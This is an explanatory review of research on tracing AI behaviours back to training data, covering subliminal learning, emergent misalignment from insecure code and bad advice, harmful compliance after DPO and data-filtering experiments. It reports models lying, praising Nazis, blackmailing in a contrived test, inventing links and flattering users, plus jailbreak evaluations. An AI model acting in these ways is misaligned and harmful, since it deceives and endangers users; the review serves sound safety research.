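Text similarity is almost useless here because the list "412, 533, 654" has no more to do with wolves than with cats, and encoders barely distinguish one number from another. If an investigator ranked the examples by their similarity to "My favourite animal is the wolf", the order would probably depend on incidental differences in length and format. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal would get much the same scores.

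The effect also depends on training details that aren't in the numbers. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves. They varied the rank of the LoRA update, which limits how many independent directions the added weights can use. They also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, which identified the student as either Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a wolf. Without the LoRA update, it was 8.9%.

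| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The rows with different prompts hardly change with rank, so they probably reflect how often each prompt leads the model to name a wolf regardless of the numbers. When the prompts match, training on the numbers can make nearly every answer name a wolf or have no visible effect, even though an embedding of the numbers would be the same in every cell.

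The effect does not require LoRA, although Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it vanished when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where the teacher gets its bias from a vector added to its activations instead of from an instruction, transfer persisted under full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). The effect is still clearly fragile, since Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, and none for dolphins in Qwen.

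### Teachers and students with different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified version of the argument, the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that created its preference. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on input $x$ with respect to its weights (the Jacobian). The two models' outputs on $x$ then differ by about $J_x\delta$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with $\delta$ is

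$$\eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2$$

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's preference, to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer. If the two models started from different weights, the argument no longer applies.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters, using models with no chat training. They measured the probability of the animal's name as the next token. Each student had a matched control, trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students ended with a higher probability than every control, and the median gain among those students.

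| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Students would rarely beat every control by chance, and all of these results were statistically significant. A shared base model is therefore not necessary for the numbers to have an effect, but it makes the effect much larger. The gains across Pythia models may overstate what happens in practice, since the largest gains often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

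Even two stages of the same model respond differently to the same training text. Tang and colleagues built teachers and students from checkpoints saved during Pythia-160M's pretraining. Numbers generated by a teacher built on the 85,000-step checkpoint affected students built on later checkpoints more than students built on the 85,000-step checkpoint itself. The ability to transmit a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one.

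Some of the signal is in the text, in how often each number appears. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. These random lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Counting the numbers might therefore show that a teacher was unusual, but not that it preferred wolves, because the link between those frequencies and wolves exists only in the models.

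In another of their experiments, the student wrote the training text itself by continuing ordinary documents, and it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Among the small Pythia models, pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage. An investigator who embedded this training text would be studying the student's own writing.

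Activations are more informative. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student trained on a steered teacher's output learns the teacher's steering vector, even when it doesn't express the trait. The researchers detected this by measuring, on number sequences, the cosine between the change in the student's activations and the change in the steered teacher's. This fits the earlier result in which the Activation Difference Lens produced "cat" and "kitty" from a model trained only on numbers.

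### Insecure code, secure code and a stated purpose

The numbers at least came from a model with the trait they passed on. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model acquires behaviour far worse than anything in its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three datasets of the original experiment:

- **Insecure:** the user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant writes code with a security flaw. The user hasn't asked for a flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it.
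- **Secure:** the user makes the same requests, and the assistant writes secure code.
- **Educational:** the assistant gives the same flawed answers as in the insecure set, but the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

Models trained on the insecure set praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Models trained on the other two sets did not. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, misconduct rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational set still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure set.

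Comparing embeddings would work poorly for both controls. If an investigator embeds only the answers, the insecure and educational sets give identical vectors, although only the insecure set causes broad misconduct. Embedding the prompts as well would separate the two sets, but by references to classes and teaching, which don't resemble hostility to people or its absence. The secure answers use different code, but the difference can be as small as setting a file's permissions to 600, which restricts it to the owner, instead of 777, which lets every user of the machine change it.

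The result also depends on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds each. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned with both seeds, while three did with one seed and six with neither.

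The educational control also has more effect than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they wrapped the same questions in a request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. For GPT-4o trained on the educational set, the rate was only 0.3% even with the request for class materials.

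### Predicting which prompts change

Embedding similarity may be better for predicting where a new behaviour will appear than for finding its cause. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. An encoder would probably place the fishing prompt closer to the poisonous recipes.

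In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with activations. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured the cosine distance between the base model's activation at a middle layer and its average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness.

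Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, which makes the −0.73 correlation look somewhat stronger. Still, the result shows that the spread of misconduct isn't random. The study used each model's own activations, so it's unclear whether an off-the-shelf encoder would predict the spread as well.

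The same study found changes that similarity of content doesn't explain. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question didn't change its meaning, but the harmfulness of the answers varied widely with the tokens. For these altered questions, distance from the training data had almost no correlation with harmfulness (−0.06 to −0.12 in three models). The researchers also fitted a direction to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores on other prompts, and its correlation with harmfulness was 0.53 to 0.75.

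A misalignment direction from a model trained on one dataset can also mislead about a model trained on another. Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a version of Olmo 3.1 32B trained on insecure code and removed it from the activations of a version trained on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Investigators who use a probe to trace emergent misalignment should therefore build it from the model they are studying.

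### Why a local edit can spread

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a general explanation of how training on one kind of input can change the output on another. Every fine-tuning example pushes the weights along certain directions, given by the rows of its Jacobian $J_x$. The directions from all the examples span what the researchers call the fine-tuning tangent space. If moving the weights along those directions also changes the outputs on some set of test inputs, fine-tuning can't avoid changing those outputs.

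To measure this overlap, let

$$K = \mathbb{E}\big[J_x^\top J_x\big]$$

where the average is over the test inputs. For a weight change $v$ of length 1, $v^\top K v$ is approximately the mean squared change in the test outputs. The overlap $\gamma^2$ is the smallest value that this quantity takes for any such $v$ in the fine-tuning tangent space. An overlap above zero means that no direction available to fine-tuning is harmless to the test outputs.

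The theorem is easiest to follow for a linear model, whose output is the dot product of its weights and the input, $\theta\cdot x$. The Jacobian is then just the input itself, and the tangent space contains every combination of the fine-tuning inputs. Stack those inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $r$ be the list of changes that fine-tuning has to make to their outputs. The weight change $\Delta$ must satisfy $X\Delta = r$. Gradient descent finds the shortest such $\Delta$, which lies in the tangent space, so

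$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\cdot x)^2\big] = \Delta^\top K\Delta \;\ge\; \gamma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2\lVert r\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the most that $X$ can stretch any vector. The first inequality is the definition of overlap. The second holds because $X$ turns $\Delta$ into $r$, so $\Delta$ can't be shorter than $\lVert r\rVert/\sigma$. A larger edit or a larger overlap forces a larger change elsewhere.

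Suppose we fine-tune a linear model on the single input (1, 0) to raise its output by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is (1, 0). It adds 10 to the output for (10, 0), which is 9 units away from the training input, but doesn't change the output for (0, 1), which is only 1.4 units away.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound for nonlinear models trained with squared error, provided fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the Jacobians stay nearly constant. The bound is most useful for small fine-tuning sets, because adding examples adds directions, which can lower the smallest value but never raise it. A low overlap still doesn't guarantee that an edit stays local.

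The researchers first trained models on inputs from two groups, then changed the labels of a few examples from one group and fine-tuned on those. The outputs for the other group moved too, and they moved more when the two groups shared more directions in input space. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the mean squared change in a linear model rose from 0.003 when the groups shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all of them, and in a small attention network it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. A penalty for moving the weights away from their original values made the weights move less, but the change still spread to the other group.

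A second experiment separated overlap from distance. The fine-tuning and test inputs had the same average, but the variance of the test inputs was larger by a factor $c$. As $c$ grew, the test inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning inputs, yet their outputs changed more. A prediction that fine-tuning affects distant inputs less would therefore have been wrong here.

This is weaker evidence against text similarity than it may seem. In the linear model, longer inputs produce larger changes in output, and the bound for this case grows in proportion to $c$. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would have stayed about the same as $c$ grew, missing the trend but not reversing it. In the first experiment, inputs with more directions in common did affect each other more. The models were also tiny, with at most one attention layer, and their inputs were five tokens of 80 numbers each rather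 than real text. The researchers suggest that overlap could explain emergent misalignment, but they haven't tested this in a language model.

### Tracing harmful answers to insecure code

If shared weight directions connect insecure code with hostile answers, their gradients should be similar even though their texts are not. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* in October 2026, using SimpleLoRIF. This method computes each example's gradient in only the last four blocks of the network. For each weight matrix, it compresses the gradient to a 32-by-32 grid and then to 64 numbers. It scores two examples by the dot product of their compressed gradients, with no correction for curvature.

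The researchers used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by average gradient similarity to those answers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

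| Model that supplied the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The gradients connect the insecure code with the harmful answers well for Mistral but only weakly for Qwen. For Qwen, the connection reverses when the harmful answers come from Mistral, and secure code scores higher than insecure code about three quarters of the time. Gradients from the models before fine-tuning are nearly useless here, so this method couldn't have identified the insecure code as dangerous before anyone trained on it.

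The high AUC could also come from what the fine-tuned models had already seen. They had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so their gradients on the two sets would differ anyway. Repeating the test with a model trained on the secure code would show how much of the separation comes from this.

Reddy and colleagues don't report how well an off-the-shelf text encoder separates the same 12,000 examples, and the main subliminal learning experiments don't test one on the number sequences. The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from Sun and colleagues' dataset of buggy code, where embeddings failed to predict how Olmo's values changed. An encoder might still match Qwen's 0.604, for example if the secure code contained more comments about safety.

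### Filtering a large training set

Ordinary data can do harm too, even without flaws like those in insecure code. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on widely used instruction data with no harmful content can weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues looked for such data in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples. They scored every example by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the remainder SafeTulu. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

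They compared SafeTulu with the full collection, the collection minus a random 20%, and the collection minus the 20% that an LLM judge rated least safe. They tested the trained models with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random removal | LLM judge | SafeTulu |
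|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model, mostly without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. It also gave the lowest rates against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful topic over several harmless-looking turns, though the differences were smaller. For Qwen, the rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, compared with 39.7% for the judge.

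The judge was a weak baseline when the researchers removed 20% of the data. It rated each example from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including mathematics, code and tables, which suggests that much of the 20% was a random draw from examples it rated safe. When the researchers removed only 10% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with the judge and 33.7% with gradients, a difference well within the noise. The advantage of gradients is that they find more data worth removing once the visibly unsafe text is gone.

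Much of what the gradient filter removed looks harmless, including some refusals of dangerous requests. In one mathematics subset, examples in which a Python program crashed were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among those kept. The filter also tended to remove simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they haven't tested this by removing only those examples. Gradients also depend on an answer's format, so some of these examples may have scored highly because they were formatted like the unsafe answers.

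The gradients for all four experiments came from one small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which had not been trained on Tulu 3. The scores transferred between models here, unlike some of the scores for insecure code. Reddy and colleagues think a general loss of safety leaves a signal that is more widely shared across models than the one left by emergent misalignment, because the link between insecure code and hostile answers is so indirect.

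### Bad advice with unequal effects

Some openly harmful training examples change a model much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026) studied three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. Training OLMo 3 7B on the 5,900 career examples made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, and retrained the model without part of the data.

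Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The pattern also held between these extremes. When the researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment.

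Judging the text didn't predict these effects as well. The researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by WildGuard's scores reduced misalignment no more than filtering by EK-FAC did. An LLM judge found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities affected misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

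The most influential examples also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity to measure influence in ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. For the car advice, most models' rankings of the examples correlated with each other at 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance doesn't explain most of the disagreement between models.

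Retraining supported the view that a training example's influence depends on the model. When the researchers filtered OLMo's training data with scores from other models, the difference between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. An off-the-shelf encoder would rank the examples the same way for every model.

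## Testing an attribution by retraining

A method that ranks training examples by their influence on a behaviour predicts that the behaviour would be weaker if the top examples had been left out of the data. Anyone with the starting checkpoint and the training set can test this by retraining the model without those examples.

### The test and its noise

The full test has five steps:

1. Rank all the training examples by their predicted contribution to the behaviour.
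2. Remove the top share, such as 5% or 10%. With preference data, another option is to keep the pairs and swap the accepted and rejected labels.
3. Retrain from the same checkpoint as the original run, with the same settings.
4. Measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the ranking, and measure general ability on standard benchmarks.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random examples, and repeat both versions with several random seeds.

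The random removal is necessary because shrinking the dataset can weaken a behaviour no matter which examples are removed. The benchmarks show whether the behaviour faded only because the model got worse at everything.

Small evaluations are noisy. If a model shows a behaviour in half of 100 independent answers, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, it is $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}$, or about 7 points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall of that size 80% of the time requires about 390 answers per model.

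Collecting more answers from each model doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose models trained on the same data with different seeds have misalignment rates that vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each model gives 440 answers. The standard error of a comparison between two runs is then about 6.6 points, and it falls to 1.9 with 12 runs on each side. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs and 440 answers per run in their study of bad career advice, which makes their fairly small result easier to believe. Misalignment fell from 45% to 40% after they removed the most influential fifth of the data. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

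If removing the top-ranked examples doesn't reduce misalignment, the ranking may still be right, because the remaining examples may be enough to cause it. In the same study, training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so removing the top 20% leaves far more than enough. Training on only a tenth of the data was a more sensitive test. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

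A stricter control draws the random examples from the same subject area as the top-ranked ones. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes a test of this kind on pretraining data. Its researchers had Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category instead of retraining it. The model's score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from that category. This control would be particularly useful for testing a text embedding, which might beat ordinary random removal just by finding the right topic.

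### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri ran a retraining test on a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of answers when the user added "no more than 50 words".

Their method matches two difference vectors. Let $a(x,y)$ be the activation of the SFT checkpoint at one layer, averaged over the answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first vector describes the change in behaviour. For each of 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, they subtracted the activation for the old answer from the one for the new answer, and then averaged the results:

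$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

The second vector describes a training pair. It is the activation for the accepted answer minus the activation for the rejected one, $a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)$. A pair's score is the cosine between the two vectors. This method extends persona vectors from named traits to any difference between two checkpoints. Adding $v$ to the SFT model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, while it still refused nearly all other harmful requests.

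The highest and lowest scores show why the sign matters. In one of the top five pairs, the user requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the accepted answer complies while the rejected one refuses. In the lowest-scoring pair, the user requests exaggerated insults, and the accepted answer is the refusal. An encoder that embedded each pair as one text would probably place these two pairs close together.

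The researchers removed the top-ranked pairs from a training set of 378,000 and repeated DPO. They tested each new model on 120 harmful prompts from real users, with 100 answers per prompt. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. The reduction was smaller when they ranked pairs with an LLM judge, which scored how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, or with a version of the gradient method LESS adapted to DPO. At the smallest removal, however, both alternatives did better than the probe, so the best method depends on how much data an investigator is willing to remove.

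Swapping the labels of the same 30,000 pairs cut the behaviour by 78%, with a small drop in maths scores. Removing the pairs left maths and instruction-following about the same, and both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping may not be a better test of the ranking despite the larger reduction, because swapped pairs train the model to refuse, which could suppress the behaviour even if the original pairs had not caused it. The result should be compared with the effect of swapping labels on other pairs that contain one refusal and one compliant answer.

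Dropping whole sources had the largest effect. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair with an answer from the four worst models cut the behaviour by 84%. This figure isn't fairly comparable with the other two, because the removal would drop about 37% of the data if all 20 models had contributed equally. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models.

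Goodfire reports that ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The probe's figure excludes the work of building it. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers used 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each with formatting instructions and 100 without, from both checkpoints. A language model then had to score these 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as the judge read. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them. An investigator who already has examples of the behaviour would avoid most of this cost.

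### When removal does no better than chance

In a study of OLMo 3, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026) had much less success with similar methods. They first tested the methods on data where they knew which examples caused the misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, training on which causes emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

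| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge did best because a reader can tell risky financial advice from ordinary chat. When the harm is this visible, reading the text is enough. Removing more bad examples did not always reduce misalignment more. Activation differences caught slightly fewer than EK-FAC did, but the retrained model gave half as many misaligned answers. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad advice does more damage than the rest, although part of the gap could also be chance, since each method had only one training run.

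The researchers then looked at broader behaviours that appear during SFT, such as refusing requests, using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They trained a LoRA update on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's SFT data. For each behaviour and method, they removed the top 10% of examples in one round and the top 25% in a second.

No method generally beat random removal, and some often did worse. In one experiment, the researchers used the judge to remove more and more of the data that seemed to teach a both-sides framing. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed random examples. With only 100 test questions per behaviour, the study could have missed a modest advantage. But a method that worked as well as the judge did on the financial data should have clearly beaten random removal for at least some of the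 behaviours.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it. The researchers also tested the reverse, starting with a model trained only on coding problems and adding the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. This model refused more often than the one trained without the top 10%.

### Behaviours without a small set of causes

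Most of the other behaviours don't seem to come from a small set of examples. Training on coding problems alone or reasoning problems alone produced many of them. Rosser and colleagues think that the model already had an assistant-like character before SFT, and that almost any assistant data brings it out. Late in pretraining, OLMo 3 is trained on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning, a stage called mid-training, and some of that material overlaps with the SFT data.

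The researchers tested this by cutting off a finished model's answer just before the behaviour appeared and asking the mid-trained model to continue. The results suggested that the mid-trained model already had most of the behaviours. When they started from a checkpoint that had not been through mid-training, training on a narrow slice of the data reproduced less of the full data's effect, which also supports their explanation.

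Validating feelings fits less well, because the continuation test indicated that SFT had taught this behaviour, yet the researchers list only refusal as removable. They also raise the possibility that every coding answer carries a faint trace of the behaviour, as in subliminal learning. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* provides some support for this idea. It examines a version of Gemini that had only been through SFT, which was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The study attributes both mostly to behaviours carried over from the teacher, the model that wrote the SFT answers. If the traces run through all of a teacher's answers, removing only those that visibly show the behaviour won't help much.

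Most surprisingly, when Rosser and colleagues deleted the bold markers from training documents, the retrained model used bold as often as before. One reader disputed this after a quick, informal replication with Claude, in which removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. According to the reader, the original test had changed only the coding data. The reader also couldn't reproduce the rise in bold answers from 29% before SFT to 96% after it, and measured 69% before SFT, possibly because the questions were different. If the starting model already used bold that often, SFT had much less room to increase it. The reader warned that the replication could be off in subtle ways, so the effect of removing bold remains unclear.

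The experiment may also understate what filtering can do in full-scale training. By one measure, the model from this smaller fine-tuning run behaved like an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version of OLMo 3. An investigator who gets a null result like this one should train on an unrelated slice of the data. If the behaviour still appears, looking for a better ranking is probably a waste of effort.

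### Rewriting the answers

Deletion can also fail when the ranking contains useful information. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, September 2026) used an influence function to find SFT examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the data order fixed. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

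The researchers then kept the prompts but replaced the answers with statements that the question can't be answered. OLMo 2 7B originally declined 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised this to 50%, compared with 60% for examples from the top of the ranking and 63% for those from the bottom.

The ranking identified examples that were useful for teaching the new behaviour, but that doesn't mean it identified what caused the old one. Examples from both ends of the ranking worked, so the sign of the score, which is supposed to separate helpful examples from harmful ones, made little difference here. Many of the selected examples were already related to unanswerable questions. An off-the-shelf encoder might also find such prompts, but the researchers didn't include one among the selection methods they compared.

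Results for safety were more mixed. When the researchers rewrote answers to comply with requests, OLMo 2 7B's score on the safety benchmark HarmBench fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with top-ranked examples and to 0.63 with random ones. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, random examples lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.35, almost as much as top-ranked ones, which lowered it to 0.33. Rewriting the top-ranked answers as refusals made the model safer, but its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

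### Predicting the effects of preference data

Goodfire's later paper *Predictive Data Debugging* looks for problems in preference data before training. Its method runs the accepted and rejected answers through the model, breaks the activations into sparse features, and uses statistical tests to find which features separate the two groups. The paper reports that the resulting predictions explained 90% of the variance in what models learned from DPO.

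The main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 pairs used for the Olmo models. Training on it made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced part of this to prompts that present a request as fiction. Repairing the data or the training process prevented the loss of safety, and general performance still improved by a similar amount. The researchers also found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Ai2 notes that researchers could trace these effects because it publishes the individual accepted and rejected answers.

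The paper behind this research, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Remove the examples or tokens that express it.
- Ask for the trait in the training prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to show it by default.
- Add the trait's direction to the activations during training, for the same reason.
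- Subtract a score for the trait from the reward.

To check these methods, the researchers planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B. One trait was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, which the trained model did in about half its answers. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but removing tokens was less reliable when a trait was spread broadly through the text. Rosser and colleagues' negative results for broad behaviours are consistent with this.

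Tracing a behaviour correctly doesn't guarantee a fix. After training on Dolci, models gave more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. The researchers found the responsible cluster, but their methods only partly reduced the problem. They also couldn't fully stop the models from praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics.

### Retraining tests of text embeddings

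Few retraining tests include an off-the-shelf text embedding. In the clearest results, from Sun and colleagues, the encoder GTE-Small was barely better than guessing at predicting the losses of retrained models, except on safety data. Its average correlation was 0.077, below the 0.100 for TF-IDF, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rarer words more weight.

In a second test, the researchers used each method to select 1,000 training examples for each of 66 language tasks. Models trained on GTE-Small's selections did better than models trained on random examples, but worse than models trained on examples chosen with gradients. Embeddings can therefore help find data that teaches a task, even when they barely predict how a particular subset changes the loss.

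Image models show a similar gap between plausible matches and causal ones. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that general-purpose image encoders rank sensible-looking examples highest, but that tests that removed those examples gave relatively weak results. So a convincing-looking list of training examples is not enough evidence for an attribution.

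The opposite can happen too, when a method misses the obvious examples but finds ones that matter. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that each supported a known fact. They measured how many supporting documents each method ranked in its top 50, then removed its top ten examples and retrained. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Supporting documents found | Facts still correct after removal |
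|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% |
| RepSim | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% |

LESS found almost none of the supporting documents, yet removing the documents it picked did the most to make the model lose the facts. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that LESS identifies what influenced the model. But the comparison doesn't include removing random documents, so it's also possible that LESS picked documents the model needed to answer this kind of question at all.

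Their safety test gave a similar result. With this model, RepSim had been nearly perfect at finding the hidden unsafe examples, and LESS had been much worse. After the researchers removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, 74% of answers to JailbreakBench prompts were unsafe with RepSim and 55% with LESS. These are averages over repeated sampling, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

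Training examples that affect a model also don't always look relevant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three gradient-based methods by retraining small GPT-2-style models on controlled splits of the training data. The examples those methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. An encoder that ranks examples by resemblance would tend to miss the ones that lacked it.

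The encoders in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison are much stronger than GTE-Small, but the researchers didn't retrain any models to test the rankings.

The low cost of embeddings matters less when an investigation includes retraining. In Rosser and colleagues' study, retraining took more time and money than all the rankings, so most of the cost of adding an embedding ranking to such a study would come from a few more training runs. The OLMo 2 case would be a good place to try this, since Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe only with a judge and gradients. An investigator could replace the activations in both difference vectors with text embeddings, remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, retrain, and see how close the reduction comes to 63%.
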